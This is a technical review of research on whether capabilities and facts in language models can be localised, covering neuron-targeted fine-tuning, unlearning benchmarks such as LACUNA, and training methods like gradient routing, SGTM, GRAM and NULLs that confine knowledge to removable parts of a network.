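Most fine-tuning aims to improve a broad skill, not to change one fact. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that neurons can be located for capabilities but not for individual facts. When they reworded a fact, the selector from Dai and colleagues chose sets of neurons that overlapped by only 37.3% on average. (Their introduction gives 27.5%.)

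They then averaged almost the same attribution score over many examples from one dataset and kept the neurons with extreme averages, usually 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons selected using each half of GSM8K, the collection of mathematics problems, overlapped by 96.4%. This overlap shows that the ranking is stable, but Eswar and colleagues found with other selection methods that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

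To find out whether these neurons are good ones to train, Huang and colleagues compared them with an equal number of random neurons. A third run set the selected neurons' weights to zero and trained all the others. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B after ten passes through the training data:

| Neurons trained | Mathematics | Emotion labels | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 |
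| Random | 5.3 | 15.0 | 53.1 |
| Selected | 25.8 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| All except the selected ones | 25.1 | 50.0 | 46.5 |

Fine-tuning the selected neurons scored far higher than fine-tuning random ones on mathematics and emotion, but only 2.6 points higher on code. Huang and colleagues didn't train the whole intact model, so the experiment can't measure the benefit of changing only a few weights. The run in the last row started from a damaged model, so it can't replace that comparison. It still learned to label emotions better than the run with the selected neurons did, so the model can learn this task without those neurons.

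The higher mathematics scores may only mean that the model learned to give its answer in the right form. Huang and colleagues mention that these problems require some skill at multiple choice, and with four options, guessing would score about 25%. Learning the form of the answer would also explain why training the emotion neurons on emotion data raised the mathematics score by 24 points, almost as much as training the mathematics neurons on mathematics (25 points).

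The ablation results also suggest that the neurons aren't specific to one capability. Zeroing the neurons selected for mathematics lowered the emotion score by 16 points, as did zeroing those selected for code. Zeroing those selected for emotion lowered it by 14. The selector may be finding neurons that many tasks use. Training them could be efficient and useful in practice, but its success wouldn't show that mathematics or emotion has its own location.

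### Unlearning and language transfer

The assumption that location helps is especially common in unlearning, where researchers hope to remove a piece of knowledge by training only the weights that hold it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this assumption in controlled experiments and concluded that it doesn't hold. They don't rule out removing knowledge by training a few selected weights, but they object to treating the restriction itself as a sign that the removal will be effective. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to change when editing facts.

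A negative result in an ordinary model has two possible explanations. The selector may have picked the wrong weights, or it may have picked the right ones, but training them worked no better than training others. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing one selector with another can't show which explanation is correct, because it measures only whether the two selectors agree. An experiment that plants the knowledge in known weights can distinguish between the explanations.

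In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to use the location of language-specific neurons to improve a model instead of removing something from it. They wanted models trained on a task in English to do better at the same task in languages with less training data. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected neurons for each language with methods that included the entropy score from Tang and colleagues.

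They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W. A mask M limits the addition to the selected neurons:

W′ = W + M ⊙ (BA)

These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Feed-forward neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Target language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
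| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |

Training the language neurons made no real difference, and training random neurons gave similar results. But this isn't a strong test of whether location matters. All the runs also trained the attention layers, which may have been enough to learn the task, as Mondal and colleagues suggest. The training examples were also all in English. A neuron selected for being active on Vietnamese and quiet on most other languages would receive only a small gradient from English text, so it could hardly have changed. Training on Vietnamese examples would test the idea better, although the study aimed to do without them.

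Zeroing the same neurons can still hurt performance. In Llama 3.1, zeroing those selected by entropy lowered the share of exactly correct answers on a separate question-answering test from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. It made little difference on the sentence-judging task. This fits the earlier evidence that language neurons help a model to read and write a language. Such neurons may be important for producing answers without being a good place to teach the model a new task. However, zeroing neurons chosen by Mondal and colleagues' other selector had almost no effect on the question-answering scores, so the result depends on the selector.

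### Does the location change during training?

All these methods choose the neurons before training starts. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because training can move a task to other parts of the model. Suppose a model does a task with components B₁ and B₂, but ordinary fine-tuning would shift it to A₁ and A₂, which can do it better. A researcher who locates the task first will train B₁ and B₂ and freeze A₁ and A₂. The wrappers that Jain and colleagues found illustrate how this could happen, since the new step was in neurons that hadn't been part of the old skill.

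For each task, Chen and colleagues look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour, and use three measures to follow the circuit during training. The components are whole weight matrices in attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not neurons.

The first, circuit distance, is the total change in how much each connection affects the output:

distance = Σ |effect before training − effect after training|

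The second, circuit stability, measures how consistently a task's examples depend on the same connections. The researchers measure the effects twice, on two random samples that each contain a fifth of the task's data, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of measurements. If the correlation is low, different examples still depend on different connections.

The third measure, circuit conflict, counts clashes between the task being trained and a task that the model should keep. The researchers write each task's requirements as a logical formula and use a solver to find the smallest group of requirements that can't all be met. Counting the shared components instead would exaggerate the conflict, because some tasks can use either of two components and so can give one up.

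Circuit distance is an imperfect measure of how much a task has moved between connections. If two connections have effects of 0.2 and 0, and training changes them to 0.4 and 0, the distance is 0.2 even though the task has stayed in the first connection. If training instead changes them to 0.1 and 0.1, half of the task has moved to the second connection, and the distance is also 0.2.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on several tasks while training them to remain able to answer school science questions. The circuits changed a lot, even for choosing the right pronoun, which the models already did with more than 85% accuracy. More training data made the circuits more stable but hardly affected the distance.

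Attention changed more than the feed-forward layers, but this comparison is uncertain because the distance is a sum over connections and these models have far more attention heads than feed-forward blocks. Comparing tasks within the same model is safer. The distances in the feed-forward layers were 0.41 and 0.46 (in units of 10⁻⁵) for two factual tasks, and 0.74 and 0.84 for two tasks that involve following a pattern, such as reversing a list.

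Chen and colleagues then ran all three kinds of training needed to separate the effect of location from the effect of training fewer weights. For arithmetic in Mistral, they trained the whole model, 800 components from the circuit, or 800 random components with the same proportion of attention and feed-forward matrices. Training only the circuit gave better accuracy and less conflict than training the whole model, but it was not substantially better than training random components. The benefit therefore came mostly from changing fewer weights. When they enlarged the circuit, training it beat training random components, as would be expected if the smaller circuit had left out parts the task needed.

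They also compared two unlearning tasks. The first was to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The second was to remove the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The model should still be able to answer the science questions after unlearning.

| Components trained | Biology (lower is better) | Science questions | Pattern (lower is better) | Science questions |
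|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5 | 46.7 | 12.7 | 32.4 |
| Random | 28.4 | 44.1 | 4.8 | 35.9 |
| Located | 26.4 | 45.7 | 4.5 | 36.7 |

For the pattern task, training fewer components helped with both goals, and choosing them by location added less than a point to either. For biology, choosing components by location improved both results by about 2 points over choosing them at random. Training all components removed less of the biology but preserved slightly more of the science.

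Chen and colleagues conclude that location-based methods have an "illusion of effectiveness" because researchers mostly test them on factual knowledge, which moves little during training. "Illusion" seems too strong. If facts stay roughly where they are, it is reasonable to locate them before training, and the advantage is real for that kind of task. The gap between the two tasks is also small, and one example of each is weak evidence for a general rule about knowledge and skills.

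The rule fits some of the other results. FiNE and TNF-DA both change facts in feed-forward neurons, and both work better than changing random neurons. They also train on one fact at a time, which may leave little opportunity for anything to move. Huang and colleagues' results fit less well, because their selected neurons beat random ones at labelling emotions, which isn't factual recall.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose locating the components that the task will use after training. In a first test, they fine-tuned the whole model, found its arithmetic circuit, and then trained only that circuit's components in the original model. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions.

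The procedure isn't yet practical, since it requires a complete fine-tuning run to find out which components to train in the next one. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting the later circuit from the gradients at the start of training, and report that components selected by gradient did better than others on circuit distance. A gradient measures how a change in a weight would affect the loss, whereas ablation measures how much the model relies on a component now. The best components to train may therefore not be the ones whose removal does the most damage.

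## What happens when training fixes the location in advance?

When training confines a capability to a reserved part of a network, deleting that part can remove the capability about as thoroughly as leaving the relevant text out of the training data. So ablation can work well once the location is known. But the location is known in these networks only because training put the capability there, and we can't learn from them where capabilities are located in an ordinary model.

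Networks of this kind are also useful for testing localisation methods, whose answers nobody can check in an ordinary model.

### A test with an answer key

*LACUNA* plants facts in known weights so that attempts to locate them can be checked. It continued the training of two published models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people. The people were divided into six groups, and each group was assigned its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

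The models memorised enough email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers for a test, though fewer than when every weight could change. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, they memorised too little to be usable.

The researchers then used three groups as the forget set and three as the retain set, and tried to remove the forget set with existing methods. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits feed-forward layers that earlier work chose with the help of causal tracing. MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the two sets differ. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can change any weight. For comparison, an "oracle" combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and changed only the weights in which the researchers had planted the forget set.

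The precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of editing than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. Editing at random would score 0.5 and perfect targeting would score 1. These are the results for email addresses in the larger model:

| Method | Precision | Answer tokens still right, forget set | Answer tokens still right, retain set | Change on MMLU (points) |
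|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

The oracle's precision is high by construction, since it could change only the right weights. None of the three real methods targeted those weights noticeably better than chance, even though the researchers tried several ways of measuring the edits and reported the most favourable one.

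Precision wasn't necessary to stop the model from giving the answers. MemFlex removed as many answers as the oracle did, with the same small loss on MMLU. But MemFlex lowered the probability of the retained answers almost to zero, while the oracle kept it at 99.9%. The tokens of those answers were still the model's top choices after MemFlex.

To see whether the removal lasted, the researchers retrained the models on the details of other invented people and then prompted them repeatedly about the forgotten ones. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the oracle. *LACUNA* takes this as a sign that precise edits erase facts instead of hiding them. But SimNPO resisted recovery of phone and licence numbers as well as the oracle did, even though its precision was near chance, and in the larger model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. *LACUNA*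 also includes no run that applies the oracle's training to an equal number of random weights, so some of the oracle's advantage may come from changing few weights.

The test is harder than it needs to be for methods that work with whole neurons. Because the researchers scattered each group's weights at random, about 15% of the weights in nearly every neuron belong to the forget set, and no choice of neurons could separate them from the rest. Facts that a model stored in a more orderly way might be easier to find. In early trials, models memorised about as much with masks made of whole neurons and attention heads. A test with those masks would suit neuron ablation better.

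### Sending gradients to reserved neurons

*LACUNA* uses a form of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed in order to delete capabilities. The model makes its predictions as usual. When the gradient passes back through the network, the training program multiplies it by a mask that depends on the example. For a neuron with activity a and a mask value m, the program replaces a with

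m a + (1 − m) stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum always equals a, so the prediction doesn't change, but the gradient that reaches the neuron is m times its normal size. If m is 0, the neuron still contributes to the prediction, but the example can't change what the neuron responds to.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use this in three steps:

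1. Expand: they add new neurons to chosen layers.
2. Route: they train the model from scratch. On chosen words in the forget set, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons, sometimes below zero, and let the new neurons learn normally.
3. Ablate: they delete the new neurons and train the model briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

They first tried this on a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They also trained a control model with the same extra neurons, deletion and repair, but no routing. Deleting its extra neurons had a negligible effect.

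When every forget story was labelled, a model retrained without those stories was the hardest to teach about forests again. Routing matched RMU on this test only after a correction for the general damage it had done. When some forget stories had no label, filtering left them in the training data, and routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, though it made the model worse on the retain set.

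Cloud and colleagues explain this with an effect they call absorption. Suppose that to predict a word about forests, the outputs of an ordinary neuron and a reserved neuron must add up to 1, and both start at 0. Each training example raises the neurons it updates by half the remaining error. Three labelled examples update only the reserved neuron, which rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. An unlabelled example then updates both neurons, but the remaining error is only 0.125, so each gains 0.0625. Deleting the reserved neuron leaves 0.0625 of the skill. Filtering would remove the labelled examples from training, so the unlabelled one would raise the ordinary neuron to 0.5.

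The results were less clean in a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these 640 neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the ablation alone wasn't specific to virology. The difference appeared only after 32 steps of retraining on general text. Compared with its level before the ablation, perplexity was then about 20% higher on virology text and 3% higher on general text, even after further training on two virology examples. The effect on virology was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in virology text.

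### Practising without the reserved part

The mask in gradient routing leaves a gap. It stops an example from changing what a neuron responds to, but the example can still change the vector that the neuron writes. It also distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems by computing every gradient normally and then discarding the ones for weights that the example shouldn't change. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

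| Training text | Reserved part while predicting | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | On | Reserved only |
| Labelled as retain | Off | All except reserved |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. In the middle row, the model is trained to work without those weights, so removing them should disrupt it less than it did in the virology test.

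In one experiment, a model with 64 million weights was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with the goal of removing Spanish afterward. One of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer were reserved for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabeled, the ablated model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of less than 0.7%. The leak was smaller in larger models, though even the largest model was tiny. Shilov and colleagues also found that Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights even with the masks switched off, which is direct evidence for absorption.

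For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. One comparison model trained without the biology articles, and another also skipped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The SGTM model ended with a higher loss on biology than either of them. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the second comparison model, probably because it still trained on those articles. Its general knowledge suffered about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less compute.

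Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model:

| Removal method | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original training data, so by then a model could have learned much of the subject from scratch. Part of SGTM's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early and compared them with SGTM at the same level of general performance, SGTM's recovery ended up following the same course as that of the model trained without biology articles.

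### Several removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each of several subjects its own small feed-forward module in every layer. A developer could then leave the virology module on for a medical laboratory and remove it for everyone else. Their method, GRAM, needs one training run, whereas filtering needs a separate run for every combination of subjects.

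A model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that gives the same loss, so a model that scores 0.6 does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through. On children's stories divided by topic, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on, and separately trained filtered models scored 0.96. With one topic's module off, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic. Even a filtered model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65, because general knowledge of English is enough to predict much of a children's story.

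GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. With complete labels, a simpler approach worked about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the four subjects, froze it and then trained a LoRA add-on for each subject. Both approaches resisted brief retraining far better than unlearning done after training. It isn't known whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

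### A combination of neurons for every article

Gradient routing and GRAM reserve a part of the model for each subject, which becomes impractical if a developer may have to remove any one of millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead assigns each document a combination of neurons. In these models, called NULLs, each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles gets its own random set of 100 sinks, and that full set is on only when the model reads that article.

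The separation comes from interference, not from blocking gradients. Training on a fact that appears in one article updates both the shared neurons and that article's sinks, but the shared neurons also change with every other article, while a given sink is on for only about one article in 80. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which shrinks the error and leaves little gradient to teach it to the shared neurons. A fact that appears in many articles keeps updating the shared neurons until they learn it.

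Each sink is still shared by roughly 75,000 articles, so it can't be said to hold the facts of any one of them. But two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average, so switching off one article's set leaves the other articles' sets mostly intact.

Ghosal and colleagues unlearn an article by running the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. In a model with 1 billion weights, this removed most facts that appeared only in the chosen article and left facts shared with other articles almost unchanged, much like retraining without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

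They also trained one model on web text and the Harry Potter books, and a control model on the web text alone. With the sinks for the books switched off, the first model matched the control on loss, on fill-in-the-blank questions and under prompts designed to extract the text. When trained on the books again, it learned them about as fast as the control did, so there is little sign that anything useful had remained in the active part of the network. By comparison, the same kind of training reversed the effects of NPO, an unlearning method, within 10 steps.

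Training this way seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. But both models scored close to chance on one benchmark, so these tests could miss a moderate loss.

A more serious limitation is that the switched-off sinks keep their weights, so anyone who can switch them on again can recover the books. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer could permanently set those weights to zero, but their experiments only switch the sinks off. Before training starts, the developer also has to decide what counts as a removable source.

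### Why this doesn't describe ordinary models

These results support ablation as a way to change a model. When the rest of the network has learned little of a capability, retraining after the reserved part is deleted has to teach most of that capability again. The weaker results in ordinary models may therefore be due more to the difficulty of finding the right units, and to how widely a capability is spread, than to deletion itself. The virology test shows that even when the location is known, deleting it can harm other abilities, because the rest of the model may have come to depend on it.

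Results from models trained this way are much weaker evidence about how ordinary training arranges a model. Cloud and colleagues' control model had the same spare neurons as their routed model, but ordinary training didn't make those neurons matter for stories about forests. In an ordinary model, gradients from text on one subject can also change neurons used for another.

The planted facts in *LACUNA* support the same conclusion. Six random, non-overlapping sets of weights could all hold the same kinds of personal details, so a fact's content doesn't seem to require a particular location. Its location depends on which weights training can change, and ordinary training can change nearly all of them.

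Some natural separation is still possible. If a neuron were active on only one subject, training on other subjects would interfere with it little, and it might learn that subject's facts first, as a sink does. But random masks keep each sink tied to its articles throughout training, while an ordinary neuron can start responding to something else at any time. *LACUNA* raises the possibility that ordinary models do not store memories in one place, and suggests that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.
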